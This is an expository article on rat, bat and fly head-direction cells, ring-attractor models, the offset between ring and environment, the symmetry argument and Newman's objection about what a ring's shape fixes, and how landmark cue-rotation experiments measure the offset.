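# Landmark anchoring and rotational arbitrariness in ring-shaped head-direction codes

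## Head-direction cells, the ring they form, and its offset

Head-direction cells are neurons that fire most when an animal's head points in a particular direction relative to its surroundings, wherever the animal is. Each cell has its own preferred direction, and together the cells cover the whole circle, so an experimenter who records enough of them can work out which way the animal is facing. Researchers have found these cells in rats and bats, and close counterparts in fish and flies. Nobody has yet located them in people, though Quanta Magazine's *How Animals Build a Sense of Direction* (2026) mentions some evidence that they exist.

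Together, the cells behave like a ring with a single peak of activity that moves around it as the head turns. The ring's structure fixes the angles between its states, so a quarter of the way around the ring corresponds to a quarter turn of the head. Landmarks and learning, rather than the ring's structure, determine which place on the ring corresponds to north or to the door of the room, and this match can differ between rooms.

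### Finding the cells

Jim Ranck, a neuroscientist in Brooklyn, discovered head-direction cells by accident in 1984. According to Quanta Magazine, he was studying what happens to signals from place cells (neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot) after they leave the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory and navigation. In the neighbouring postsubiculum, he found some cells that fired depending on which way the animal's head pointed, regardless of where the animal was.

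The full description came six years later, in Taube, Muller and Ranck's *Head-Direction Cells Recorded from the Postsubiculum in Freely Moving Rats. I* (1990). Rats chased food pellets around a grey cylinder 76 cm across. A curtain hid the rest of the laboratory, and a white card covering 100 degrees of the wall was the only deliberate asymmetry. A camera and computer used two small lights on the rat's head to calculate the direction the head was facing sixty times a second, while an electrode recorded the cell's spikes, the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal.

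To make a tuning curve from such a recording, one divides the circle into narrow bins (6 degrees wide in this experiment), divides the number of spikes in each bin by the time the head spent there, and plots the resulting firing rate against direction. A head-direction cell's curve has one peak, at the cell's preferred direction. The curves were roughly triangular, with firing rates that fell linearly on either side of the peak. The base of the triangle spanned 83 degrees on average, and the cells were nearly silent outside that range. Of the 239 cells in the sample, 61 had curves like this.

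Taube and colleagues divided the floor into twelve sections, drew a separate tuning curve for each, and found that a cell's preferred direction hardly changed from one section to another. Drawn as arrows on the floor, these directions were parallel, whereas they would have converged on the card if the cell fired at the sight of the card straight ahead. This excludes the simplest explanation of the cell's firing. The preferred direction was also stable over time. In one cell, recorded for 23 days, it stayed almost constant.

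The preferred directions in the sample were spread evenly around the circle, and a cell's location in the tissue did not predict its preferred direction. Twice, a single electrode recorded two head-direction cells at once. Their preferred directions were 96 degrees apart in one pair and 150 degrees apart in the other.

### A ring that holds one bump

The ring in a rat is therefore a diagram rather than an anatomical structure, made by arranging the cells in a circle by preferred direction, regardless of their physical order. In the fruit fly, the ring is physical. The neurons that track heading send branches into a doughnut-shaped structure, and each branch fills one wedge. The zebrafish also has an orderly layout. In *Neural dynamics and architecture of the heading direction circuit in zebrafish*, Petrucco, Lavian and colleagues (2023) observed a peak of activity that rotated through the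 hindbrain when the fish swam left or right and otherwise stayed in place for many seconds.

Most explanations of this behaviour use a ring attractor. An attractor is a state, or a family of states, into which a network's activity settles without external input. *A Model of the Neural Basis of the Rat's Sense of Direction*, by Skaggs, Knierim and colleagues (1995), describes an early ring-attractor model with few components.

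Cells on the ring strongly excite their close neighbours and inhibit cells farther away. When a patch of neighbouring cells becomes active, its cells keep one another active and silence the rest, so no second patch can survive. The only stable pattern is a single localised cluster of active cells, called the bump. The bump persists without outside input, which is why the ring can hold a heading in the dark.

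A second mechanism moves the bump, using two sets of "rotation cells", one for left turns and one for right. A right rotation cell becomes active only when it receives simultaneous input from the head-direction cell at its own place on the ring and from the vestibular system, the organs of the inner ear that register turning. It then excites the head-direction cells immediately to the right of the bump. The bump shifts right, the rotation cells at its new position become active, and the process repeats until the head stops turning. A faster turn produces a stronger vestibular signal, which moves the bump faster. With the right gain, the bump moves through the same angle as the head.

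For two decades, the evidence for this scheme was indirect. In 2017, Kim, Rouault and colleagues tested it in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, using flies whose heading neurons they had engineered to fire under laser light. They could image the whole ring while creating an artificial bump wherever they aimed the laser. As the new bump grew, the old one faded away. After they switched the laser off, the new bump stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly to neighbouring positions. In a simple winner-take-all circuit, the bump would sometimes have died out and reappeared somewhere distant. The fly's circuit permits only one bump and can hold it at a position set by neither visual input nor the fly's own turning.

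In mammals, the evidence for the ring comes from the joint activity of many cells. The Fiete Lab post *Abstract concepts in the world map to matching shapes in the brain* describes the head-direction system as literally a ring of states, which is the same in waking and sleep. A sleeping animal cannot see its landmarks, so the ring's shape is very unlikely to come from them.

The wiring fixes the differences between preferred directions but not their absolute values, because in the model the strength of the connection between two cells depends only on how far apart they sit on the ring. If the bump moves 40 degrees along the ring, each active cell receives the same excitation from its neighbours and the same inhibition from the far side as its predecessor did, so the shifted bump is exactly as stable as the original. *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation*, a current review by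 Chen, Hua and colleagues (2026), describes the bump's possible positions as a family of equivalent steady states. Vestibular input does not help to select among them, because it signals the size and direction of a turn but not the starting heading. Two cells 60 degrees apart on the ring will therefore have preferred directions 60 degrees apart in any room, but the wiring does not determine what either direction is.

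Recordings agree with this. In *Head-direction cells recorded from the postsubiculum in freely moving rats. II*, Taube, Muller and Ranck (1990) twice recorded two cells simultaneously through a series of changes to the rat's surroundings. Every change shifted both preferred directions by the same amount. Two pairs are a small sample, but five years later Skaggs and colleagues reported the same of every simultaneous recording made up to then. In *Head direction cells*, a review of the early work, Muller, Ranck and Taube (1996) wrote that each cell signals orientation relative to an "arbitrary reference direction".

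### The offset

A number can express the relation between the ring and the room. Give every place on the ring an angle, from 0 to 360 degrees. Let *b* be the angle at which the bump sits, and let *h* be the animal's heading, measured from some reference that the experimenter states. The offset *d* is then

*d* = (*b* − *h*) mod 360°

where "mod 360°" means that one adds or subtracts full turns until the result lies between 0 and 360.

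If a rat's head points 140 degrees from the reference and the bump sits at 200 degrees on the ring, the offset is 60 degrees. When the rat turns 180 degrees to a heading of 320, the bump also moves 180 degrees, passing 360 and ending at 20. Subtracting the heading from the bump's position gives −300, and adding a full turn gives 60 again. The offset stays constant as long as the bump and the head turn by the same angle.

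The offset also links a cell's place on the ring to its preferred direction. A cell at ring angle *a* fires most when the bump is centred on it, which happens when the heading is *a* − *d*. With an offset of 60 degrees, cells at 90 and 150 degrees on the ring prefer headings of 30 and 90 degrees. If the offset grows to 100 degrees, the same cells prefer headings of 350 and 50 degrees, which are still 60 degrees apart.

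To find *b*, Kim and colleagues divided the fly's ring into 16 segments and treated each as an arrow pointing outward at the segment's angle, with a length set by the segment's activity. The sum of the arrows gives an estimate of the bump's position, and they calculated the angular offset between that estimate and the orientation of the visual scene. A rat's ring has no visible zero, so experimenters usually label each cell with its preferred direction in a baseline session. This sets the baseline offset to 0, and they then measure changes from it.

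The reference direction for *h* is also a convention. Muller and colleagues measured heading from the 3 o'clock position in the overhead camera's picture, which meant nothing to the rat. Choosing another zero would have changed the offset's value without changing anything in the animal. We can therefore learn about the brain only from whether the offset changes or stays constant.

### No built-in north

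Experiments have ruled out the Earth's magnetic field, the most obvious candidate for a natural zero. In the laboratory, preferred directions follow the white card when experimenters move it, although the magnetic field does not change. The strongest outdoor evidence comes from Palgi, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Head-direction cells as a neural compass in bats navigating outdoors*. They released six Egyptian fruit bats on a barren island off East Africa, about 350 by 250 metres, and recorded 97 head-direction cells as the animals flew. Each cell kept roughly the same preferred direction over the whole island. Yet when bats flew inside a tent on the island, the preferred directions rotated relative to those outdoors, even though the magnetic field is the same inside and outside the tent. The cells also kept their tuning under cloud, so the Moon and stars did not anchor the compass either.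 Palgi and colleagues conclude, largely by elimination, that the bats had learned the layout of the island's landmarks.

Because the ring has no built-in north, its offset can change when the surroundings change, and nobody can calculate the new value in advance. When Taube and colleagues recorded in a rectangular box instead of the cylinder, the preferred direction rotated by at least 48 degrees in 8 of 10 cells. In a square box, it rotated that much in only 3 of 8 cells, so a new enclosure does not always change the offset. The offset also depends on how the animal enters. Muller and colleagues describe rats that walked from a familiar cylinder through a runway into a box they had never seen, and on this first visit the preferred direction did not change. Presumably, turn signals had updated the bump's position as the rats walked.

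Those signals work well only for short trips, because each turn adds a small error. With no outside correction, the errors accumulate and the offset drifts. Skaggs and colleagues show a session with a rat that they had disoriented beforehand. Within a few minutes, a cell's preferred direction shifted from west to south-south-west, and stray spikes from a neighbouring cell shifted with it. *The Neural Correlates of Spatial Disorientation in Head Direction Cells* (2022) reports that rats lost their directional tuning while experimenters rotated them in the dark. The tuning returned quickly afterwards, even without visual cues, but at a random angle to its earlier orientation, so the ring had survived without keeping its offset.

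Darkness alone is a weak test of whether preferred directions stay stable without external cues. Muller and colleagues cite postsubicular cells that held their preferred directions for 16 minutes with the lights off, but they suspected that the rats were using another sense. *Flexible cue anchoring strategies enable stable head direction coding* supports that suspicion, since it reports that preferred directions drifted in animals that could neither see nor smell.

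In the bats on the island, example head-direction cells were less stable while the animals were still learning their landmarks. Palgi and colleagues compared the first five minutes of a flight session with the next five. Between the two periods, the preferred directions of three cells from the first two nights shifted by 123, 48 and 39 degrees, while those of three cells from the fourth and fifth nights shifted by 7, 1 and 4 degrees.

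### What a state stands for

Philosophers call what a state represents its content. The content determines what would make the state correct or incorrect. For example, a compass needle's angle to its casing is only a physical fact, but the needle is supposed to show where north is, so it can be wrong, as when a nearby steel knife deflects it.

A street plan with no north arrow can show every junction and every angle between streets correctly, but someone who holds it turned by 40 degrees will still go the wrong way. Muller and colleagues propose that head-direction cells help rats with this problem. On their view, the hippocampus holds a map from which a rat can compute a path, but the map contains no directions, and the head-direction system puts it "into register with the environment". The ring would then act as a compass for the rat's map, but unlike a compass, it has no fixed north of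 its own.

Suppose the bump sits at 200 degrees while a rat in the cylinder faces the white card, and the next day, in a rectangular box, the same cells fire while the rat faces a blank wall. The state may have represented a different direction each day, or it may have represented only a relative direction on both days, such as "60 degrees to the left of the heading that those other cells mark". If the offset drifts by 30 degrees in the dark, the rat may be wrong about its heading, or it may be right about its heading in a frame that has turned. We cannot tell from firing rates alone which of these descriptions is correct.

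The task is to determine what a state on a ring represents, given the ring and the activity on it. The first step is to work out exactly how much the ring's shape leaves undetermined. The next is to measure the offset, by moving landmarks around the animal and seeing whether the preferred directions follow, and to trace how a landmark comes to control the offset through learning. Whatever these measurements leave undecided is a question for theories of content, which differ on what makes a state represent one thing rather than another. The same steps apply to rings outside the brain. Language models, computer programs that learn to predict text, arrange the weekdays and the months on circles, and one can ask whether words fix the orientation of these circles as landmarks fix the offset of the head-direction ring.

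## Working out what the shape of a ring leaves open

If a state on the ring gets its content only from the ring's shape, it represents a direction because the angles among the ring's states match the angles among directions in the world. Philosophers call a representation structural when at least part of its content comes from such a match. On the pure version of the view, all of its content does.

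*Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (2021), a review, reports that for head-direction cells, intervals along the ring correspond to equal intervals of heading. But many different pairings of states with directions preserve all the angles, so the shape alone doesn't determine which pairing is correct.

### The symmetry argument

Let *f* be a map that assigns a direction to every state on the ring, using each direction once. The map preserves relations if, for any two states *x* and *y*,

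angle(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) = angle(*x*, *y*)

where "angle" means the smaller angle between two points on a circle, from 0 to 180 degrees.

A symmetry, or automorphism, of the circle is a one-to-one relabelling *s* of the directions that leaves every such angle unchanged. Turning every direction by 40 degrees is a symmetry. So is reflecting every direction across the north–south line, which swaps east and west. Leaving every direction in place is also a symmetry, called the identity. The symmetries form a group, which means that undoing a symmetry, or performing one after another, always gives a symmetry.

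Now apply *f* and then *s*:

angle(*s*(*f*(*x*)), *s*(*f*(*y*))) = angle(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) = angle(*x*, *y*)

The first equality holds because *s* preserves angles, and the second because *f* does. The combined map therefore preserves relations exactly as well as *f*, but it assigns different directions to the states unless *s* is the identity. If content requires only a relation-preserving map, nothing makes *f* the correct one.

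Conversely, any other map *g* that preserves relations is *f* followed by a symmetry of the circle. To find that symmetry, we use *f* backwards to get from a direction to its state, then apply *g* to that state. This procedure turns directions into directions and preserves angles, so it is a symmetry, and applying it after *f* gives *g*. The shape therefore leaves open exactly as many pairings as the circle has symmetries.

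The rotations give all the pairings of the form *h* = *b* − *d*, where the offset *d* can take any value. The reflections give pairings of the form *h* = *c* − *b*, where *c* is a constant. Here, a bump that moves clockwise represents a head that turns anticlockwise.

The ring's shape still determines some of what its states represent. *Qualitative Structure, Automorphism Groups and Private Language*, a talk about the structure of conscious experience, argues that only what all the symmetries leave unchanged has a well-defined referent, and that individual elements do not. The ring's symmetries leave the angle between two states unchanged, so its shape can determine that two states represent directions 60 degrees apart, but not that either of them represents north.

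The shape of the ring determines the turn between any two states, but it does not mark any state as zero. Subtracting north from east gives a quarter turn, but north and east cannot be added until someone chooses a zero direction, and any direction would do. Turns, unlike directions, have a natural zero, because a turn of 0 degrees leaves the head where it was.

### Eight cells

In *Theoretical principles explain the structure of the insect head direction circuit*, Vilimelis Aceituno, Dall'Osto and Pisokas model the compass neurons of insects as a ring of eight units, because many species arrange these neurons in eight columns. They require the circuit to work the same way for every heading, and they find that the wiring that best resists noise then follows a cosine. Units 45 degrees apart excite each other with a strength of about 0.71, units 90 degrees apart have no net connection, and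 opposite units inhibit each other with a strength of 1.

If the cells are numbered 0 to 7 around the ring, a symmetry can move cell 0 to any of eight places. Cell 1 must stay next to cell 0, so it has two possible places. These two choices fix the other cells, because each has only one place at the right distance from both. The ring therefore has 8 × 2 = 16 symmetries, made up of eight rotations (including the identity) and eight reflections. The cosine wiring has the same 16, since its strengths depend only on distance.

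Suppose the original pairing matches cell 0 with north, cell 1 with north-east, cell 2 with east, and so on. A quarter-turn rotation matches cell 0 with east and cell 1 with south-east. A reflection keeps cell 0 at north but matches cell 1 with north-west. Cells 1 and 3 represent directions 90 degrees apart in all 16 pairings.

A signal that separates left turns from right turns reduces the number of possible pairings to eight. It excludes the reflections, which would have the bump move the wrong way when the head turns. If one can also label a single cell, for example by establishing that cell 0 represents north, only one pairing remains. A label without the turn signal leaves two pairings, because the reflection across the line through cells 0 and 4 does not move cell 0.

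| Facts available | Eight cells | *n* evenly spaced cells (three or more) | Continuous ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angles only | 16 | 2*n* | All rotations and reflections |
| Angles and a turn signal | 8 | *n* | All rotations |
| Angles and one label | 2 | 2 | The identity and one reflection |
| Angles, a turn signal and one label | 1 | 1 | The identity |

Any further fact that excludes some of the relabellings breaks the symmetry. The turn signal is one example. In the ring-attractor model of Skaggs and colleagues, two sets of rotation cells push the bump in opposite directions. Reflecting the ring while swapping the two sets leaves every connection the same. We can exclude the reflected pairings only because the inner ear drives one set during left turns and the other during right turns. This is a fact about what causes the activity, so a theory based only on the ring's internal shape leaves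 16 possible pairings rather than eight.

### Three things called arbitrary

Researchers often call the ring's relation to the world arbitrary, but the word can apply to three separate things.

The shape of a ring leaves open where each state sits in the tissue. Its position follows the order of the ring in the fly but not in the rat, and this difference does not affect what the state represents. Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues describe a circuit in which each unit prefers a direction 135 degrees from that of the unit beside it. Renumbering the units makes this circuit identical to one whose units are arranged in order of preferred direction. The axes on which a researcher plots population activity are similarly arbitrary, and rotating them does not change the angles between states.

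Functionally equivalent codes can also differ by more than a choice of axes. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) study tables that record, for each pair of stimuli, how similar a network's responses are. When the stimuli have symmetries, such codes can produce different tables, and in some trained networks the table drifts over time. A difference between two such tables is therefore weak evidence that two networks represent different things.

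The second is which state goes with which direction. This is what the symmetry argument leaves open, and it includes both the offset and the choice between a pairing and its mirror image. Unlike a cell's place in the tissue, the pairing affects where the animal goes.

The last thing the ring's shape leaves open is where the analyst puts zero. If the analyst moves this reference direction by 30 degrees, an offset of 60 degrees can become 90 even though nothing in the rat has changed. The offset can also become 90 because the bump has moved by 30 degrees while the rat faces the same way, which is a change in the rat. To tell these cases apart, the analyst has to keep the reference direction fixed.

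### Matching two structures without labels

The symmetry problem also arises in laboratory work that doesn't involve a theory of content. Suppose two people judge how similar nine colours look, and someone then deletes the colour names from both sets of judgements. A researcher trying to match the items in one set to those in the other can use only the pattern of similarities.

The usual method compares tables of dissimilarities. Let *D*¹(*i*, *j*) be the dissimilarity between items *i* and *j* in one system, and *D*² the same for the other. The method looks for the pairing *π* that minimises

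*L*(*π*) = Σ [*D*¹(*i*, *j*) − *D*²(*π*(*i*), *π*(*j*))]²

where the sum runs over all pairs of items. Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, use the fact that if *σ* is a symmetry of *D*¹, then *L*(*π*∘*σ*) = *L*(*π*) for every pairing *π*, where *π*∘*σ* means "apply *σ*, then *π*". The proof is short. Relabelling the items by a symmetry only changes the order in which the same terms enter the sum. No amount of data from the same items, and no better search method, can then settle the match more finely than the symmetries allow.

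Xu and Kanan's main case is nine equally spaced hues at constant saturation and brightness. In the HSV colour model, which treats hue as an angle, these form a regular ring with 18 symmetries. When Xu and Kanan ran a matching program on a synthetic ring like this, increasing the number of restarts from 5 to 320 only reduced the average error from 0.638 to 0.623. With nine irregularly placed points and the same amount of noise, the program found the correct match at every setting. In 300 repetitions on the ring, it always returned an exact rotation or reflection with an objective value of zero, so it fitted the ring perfectly even when the match was wrong.

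Adding more hues to the circle does not help either. Xu and Kanan varied the number from 6 to 72, and the hues could always be relabelled together without changing the relations between them. When they also varied saturation and brightness, relabelling the colours together did change those relations, even with only nine colours.

Human similarity judgements of the original nine hues were uneven enough for the hues to be matched correctly, even though the experiment's design left their rotational symmetry intact. Rotating the hues worsened the match by 0.26 in the observers' judgements, compared with at most 0.003 in the HSV model. With enough restarts, the program recovered the correct pairing every time.

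This bears on an old philosophical puzzle about whether one person could see red wherever another sees green, without any difference in what they say or do. *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science* (Kleiner, 2024) points out that the usual version of the puzzle assumes that colour space has symmetries. If swapping the colours were not a symmetry, the swap would change which shades the person judged to be similar. The CIELAB colour space, which Kleiner considers the closest available approximation to the human one, is very uneven and may have few symmetries. Kleiner's general criterion is that a structure singles out each of its elements if and only if its only symmetry is the identity.

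Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) prove a corresponding result for machine-learning models in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*. They consider two models of the same kind of data, with no record of which internal state in one matches which in the other. The data lie on a smooth surface, with distances between points and a density that describes how common each region is. If both models preserve these distances, one can look for a match between their states that preserves both distances and density. They prove that this match is unique exactly when the data have no symmetry other than the identity.

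They also prove that this condition holds generically. For any given surface, an arbitrarily small change to the density can remove every symmetry except the identity, and sufficiently small further changes cannot restore any of them.

If all directions on a circle are equally common, every rotation and reflection is a symmetry. If directions near north are slightly more common, rotations are no longer symmetries, because they would move this cluster, but the reflection that swaps east and west still is. Adding a smaller cluster at east removes that symmetry too. The clusters must differ in size because otherwise a reflection could swap them.

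Syrota and colleagues tested the idea on a sphere, using two independent samples related by a known rotation. One of their methods recovered the rotation to within 5 degrees when the density had three suitably placed clusters, but the error stayed large when the density was uniform or had a single cluster. When both models encoded the same points in an unknown order, the method succeeded even with the uniform density, because the gaps between three or more randomly placed points are irregular enough to identify each point.

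Xu and Kanan's more pessimistic result does not conflict with this. Experimenters tend to use evenly spaced hues, tones and orientations, which builds exact symmetries into data that would otherwise rarely have any.

### Whether unevenness can fix content

Both results concern what a researcher can recover, not what makes a state represent something. On the pure structural view, though, the two questions have the same answer. If only one pairing preserves all the relations, that pairing fixes the content and no label is needed. For example, if cells 0, 1 and 3 of the eight-cell ring are painted black, the gaps between the black cells are one, two and five steps, so every rotation or reflection other than the identity changes the pattern. If the world contains eight directions with the same pattern of marks, only one pairing of cells with directions preserves the pattern.

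Marks on the ring identify places on it, but matching those places to directions in the world requires corresponding marks among the directions. Geometry alone provides none, because the angles around a point are the same whichever way one faces. An animal's behaviour might provide some. A rat that spends most of its time in a corridor faces the end with food more often than the empty end, and hardly ever faces the side walls. Its bump will visit the corresponding parts of the ring with similar frequency, so one could estimate the offset by sliding the histogram of bump positions along the histogram of head directions until they agree. Whether that still counts as shape is debatable, because how often the animal visits a state depends on how it uses the ring.

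In the rat's postsubiculum, Taube and colleagues found preferred directions spread evenly around the circle, and *Navigational Strategies and Their Neural Correlates*, a review, describes directions as equally represented. Two studies of the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and body position, applied the Rayleigh test, which adds the preferred directions together as arrows and checks whether the sum is longer than expected by chance. *Sharp Tuning of Head Direction and Angular Head Velocity Cells* reports *P* values of 0.78 and 0.72 for two classes of cell, which gives no sign of clustering. *A novel somatosensory spatial navigation system outside the hippocampal formation* reports 0.08, with a possible bias towards the side of the arena where a white card hung.

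A high *P* value does not prove evenness, because samples are small and the test misses some patterns entirely. If cells cluster at equal steps around the circle, for example, the arrows cancel and the test misses the clustering. Keinath (2016), in *The Preferred Directions of Conjunctive Grid X Head Direction Cells*, found something like this in the medial entorhinal cortex, a region close to the hippocampus. Cells there that respond to both position and head direction favoured directions in steps of 36 degrees. Because this uneven distribution looks the same after each 36-degree rotation, it could narrow the offset to ten possibilities but not fix it.

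Even if a cluster of preferred directions removed every symmetry, it might still not determine what the states represent. Preferred directions shift together, so when Taube and colleagues moved rats from the cylinder to the rectangular box, any cluster would usually have rotated too. A cluster that lay towards the card in the cylinder would lie towards something else in the box. If the cluster determined what the states represent, the rat's compass would have to be wrong in at least one of the enclosures, and nothing about the rats' behaviour suggests that.

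The wiring is harder to judge. For the locust, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues found a connection pattern very close to a cosine, but their data came from light microscopy, which could not reveal variation between columns. For the fruit fly, they had counts of individual synapses. The average again fitted a cosine reasonably well, but the counts varied so much that other shapes remained possible. In mice, the tuning curves of head-direction cells visibly differ in shape, rather than being shifted copies of one another. *Symmetries and Continuous Attractors in Disordered Neural Circuits* shows mathematically that large networks built from such recorded curves behave like the classical symmetric ring, despite the differences among their cells.

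If the ring's wiring favoured some positions, the bump of activity would tend to drift towards them, and the animal would lose its heading whenever outside cues were missing. Even wiring lets the ring hold any heading equally well, but it also means that the ring's shape does not determine which position represents which heading.

Any real circuit has slight irregularities, and according to the generic result even a slight one can make the match unique. In practice, a near-symmetry can be almost as bad as an exact one. Syrota and colleagues tried to match models trained on photographs of faces, where flipping every picture left to right hardly changes the collection. Their method succeeded in 28 of 35 attempts, and in the other seven it mapped faces to their mirror images. Xu and Kanan showed image models striped patterns at twelve orientations and tried to match one half of each model's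 units to the other half. When the orientations were evenly spaced, 51.6% of the matches were badly wrong. Clearly uneven spacing reduced this to 19.4%, but a small random jitter brought no detectable improvement. A theory on which tiny irregularities fix content must therefore explain how the animal could use differences that noise would hide.

### Newman's objection

The symmetry argument is easy to confuse with a much more sweeping one, which the mathematician Max Newman made in 1928. In *The Analysis of Matter*, Bertrand Russell had held that science reveals only the structure of the external world. Newman replied that saying the world has a certain structure under some relation says almost nothing, because any collection with the right number of members has that structure under some relation.

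To prove the claim, we can pair the eight cells in the ring with any eight objects, such as spoons in a drawer, in any order. We then define the distance between two spoons as the distance between their cells, so two spoons are neighbours whenever their cells are. The spoons now form a ring of eight. The claim doesn't restrict which relation one may use, so this definition is enough to make it true.

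Eight cells can be paired with eight directions in 40,320 ways. All of them preserve structure if any relation will do, but only 16 do if the relation among the directions has to be the angle between them. The symmetry argument is that 16 pairings remain even if the structural view is entitled to that relation. Newman's objection is that the view isn't entitled to it. Unevenness doesn't answer this objection, because one can copy an irregular structure onto the spoons as easily as a regular one.

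Kleiner's *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science* discusses a reply from Lyre, who defends structural accounts of the mind. Lyre argues that the sense organs carry certain spatial and temporal relations over into neural activity, so nobody is free to choose these relations. The vestibular system does something similar for the head-direction ring, since a larger head turn moves the bump further. The reply depends on causes as well as shape, and theories that combine the two need separate treatment.

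Kleiner's own reply changes what a claim about structure means. Besides the relation existing as a list of pairs, there must be a real property that persists under exactly the changes that preserve the relation. Kleiner first considers two weaker conditions. Requiring only that some real property exist is too weak, because the property might have nothing to do with the relation. Requiring that it also connect the same number of things as the relation is still too weak, because very different relations can hold between two things.

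The angle between directions passes this test because it corresponds to how far the head must turn. North and east are 90 degrees apart, and a head facing north must turn 90 degrees to face east. Both facts also hold for south and west, but neither holds for south and north. The invented relation among the spoons corresponds to no such fact. Shuffling the spoons changes which pairs count as neighbours without changing anything about the spoons themselves.

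The reply depends on the distinction between real properties and invented ones. Someone who counts "being neighbours on my list" as a property of spoons can restate Newman's objection one level up. Kleiner acknowledges that the proposal may be one of a familiar group of replies that separate real relations from fictional ones. The reply also needs an account of variation. For conscious experience, this can be change from one experience to another. For the world at large, Kleiner turns to possible worlds that obey the laws of nature, and leaves open whether the reply works there. Even if it does, it fixes only the relation, so the eight-cell ring still has its 16 pairings.

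Kleiner's criterion identifies a relation by the changes that preserve it, so it also cannot distinguish between individual relations that are so irregular that only the identity transformation preserves them. This technical limit affects uneven rings in particular. Kleiner suggests that a more refined criterion might help, but also proves that no real property can correspond to such a relation under the present definitions, and is inclined to accept that structural claims cannot be about such relations.

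Kleiner's criterion is a problem for a defender of pure structure. On a ring of eight cells with eight different gaps, the distances alone can fix every cell's place without a label, but the criterion excludes them when they are treated as one relation. It does allow several relations that remove the symmetries only in combination. An uneven density of directions on an evenly connected circle could qualify, because every rotation and reflection preserves the distances, and any swap of equally common directions preserves the density.

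## Measuring the offset by rotating the landmarks

The ring's shape does not determine the offset, so an experimenter has to measure it against something outside the ring. In a cue rotation, the experimenter moves a landmark around the animal by a known angle and checks whether the preferred directions turn by the same angle.

### The procedure

1. Record several head-direction cells at once while the animal explores an enclosure with one conspicuous landmark, usually a white card on the wall of a plain cylinder.
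2. Make a tuning curve for each cell and note its preferred direction.
3. Take the animal out.
4. Turn the card by a known angle and remove anything else that the animal could use to orient itself. In the experiments of *Flexible cue anchoring strategies enable stable head direction coding*, this meant cleaning the floor with 70% ethanol to get rid of smells.
5. Put the animal back, record the same cells, and subtract each old preferred direction from the new one. Add or subtract a full turn where necessary, so that every shift lies between −180 and 180 degrees.
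6. Turn the card back and record a third time.

The last step is to return the card to its original position as a control. If the preferred directions also return to their old values, the card probably caused the shift; otherwise, the cells may have been drifting independently of it.

The shifts in preferred direction give the change in the offset. A cell at ring angle *a* has the preferred direction *a* − *d*, so if every preferred direction turns by 90 degrees, the offset *d* has fallen by 90 degrees. If the cells shift by different angles, no single change in the offset describes the shifts, which is why the procedure requires several cells.

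### Choosing the cue, the rotation and the state of the animal

Distant landmarks make better compass references than near ones. If a rat runs 20 cm sideways, the bearing of an object 40 cm in front of it changes by 27 degrees, but that of an object 10 metres away changes by about 1 degree. Head-direction cells seem to rely on the more distant cues. Zugaro, Berthoz and Wiener (2001) report in *Background, but not foreground, spatial cues are taken as references* that cells in the rat's thalamus followed the cues in the background. Rotating only a near object may therefore produce no shift, which would not show that landmarks have no influence. When near and distant cues turn by different amounts, the cells still keep the angles between their preferred directions, as Yoganarasimha, Yu and Knierim showed in 2006.

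The size of the rotation matters because a small one can disappear in measurement error, while a 180-degree rotation doesn't show which way the cells turned. A 90-degree rotation avoids both problems in a cylinder. But in a square box it moves the card from one wall to the next, so a 90-degree shift could mean either that a cell followed the card or that it stopped following the card and realigned with the wrong corner. A 45-degree rotation would distinguish between these explanations.

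The experimenter must also decide whether to disorient the animal before returning it, usually by turning it around in a covered container. A rat that hasn't been disoriented arrives with a bump that its turn signals have kept up to date, so the experiment tests whether the rotated card can override the rat's existing sense of direction and any other cues. Disorientation removes most of that conflict, which lets the experimenter test whether the card can set the offset at all.

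### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter turns the card by 90 degrees. In the first of three invented rats, cell E has a preferred direction of 310 degrees before the rotation and 39 degrees after it. Subtracting the first from the second gives −271 degrees, and adding 360 gives a shift of 89 degrees. The table lists the shifts of five cells in each rat.

| | Rat 1 | Rat 2 | Rat 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
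| Cell A | +88° | +59° | +88° |
| Cell B | +92° | +63° | −91° |
| Cell C | +85° | +60° | +93° |
| Cell D | +91° | +64° | −86° |
| Cell E | +89° | +59° | +90° |
| Mean size of shift ÷ cue rotation | 0.99 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Agreement between cells | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The ratio in the second-last row is the size of each cell's shift divided by the size of the cue rotation, which *Flexible cue anchoring strategies enable stable head direction coding* uses to measure cue control. A value of 1 means that the cell shifted as far as the card rotated, and 0 means that it did not shift.

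For the last row, one adds the shifts as arrows of length 1, as in the Rayleigh test, and divides the length of the sum by the number of cells. The result is 1 if all the cells shifted by the same angle and close to 0 if the shifts point all around the circle.

In rat 1, the card controls the offset. In rat 2, the ring turned as a unit but only two-thirds of the way, so something else is also influencing it. Rat 3 has a perfect ratio, but two of its cells turned in the wrong direction, which the ratio doesn't show because it ignores the sign of the shift. Its five cells did not all shift by the same offset, so it is doubtful that they belong to a single ring.

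If the ratio is near 0 and consistent across cells, something other than the card anchors the offset, such as a smell, a sound from the room or the animal's memory of how it entered. If the cells' preferred directions turn together on each trial but by an unpredictable angle, the ring is intact and nothing in the enclosure anchors it.

### How far the card controls the cells

When Taube and colleagues rotated the white card in their cylinder, the cells' preferred directions rotated by nearly the same angle. Each cell's peak firing rate, the range of directions over which it fired, and the asymmetry of its tuning curve hardly changed, as one would expect if only the offset had moved.

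They also removed the card. The cells still fired as strongly and over as wide a range of directions as before, whereas a cell that responded to the sight of the card would have stopped firing. The preferred direction turned by at least 24 degrees in 8 of the 13 cells.

In *Preferential use of the landmark navigational system by head direction cells in rats*, Goodridge and Taube (1995) removed the card, let the preferred directions settle at a new angle, and then put the card back. In most cases, the cells returned to their original alignment with the card. The rat's turn signals alone would have kept the bump at its new offset, so the landmark input overrode them.

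A landmark controls the offset only if the animal has learned to trust it. Knierim, Kudrimoti and McNaughton showed this in *Place cells, head direction cells, and the learning of landmark stability* (1995). They trained two groups of rats to look for food in a cylinder with a white card. They disoriented one group before each training session but not the other. For the disoriented rats, the card appeared in a different place each day relative to their sense of direction, although it had not moved in the room.

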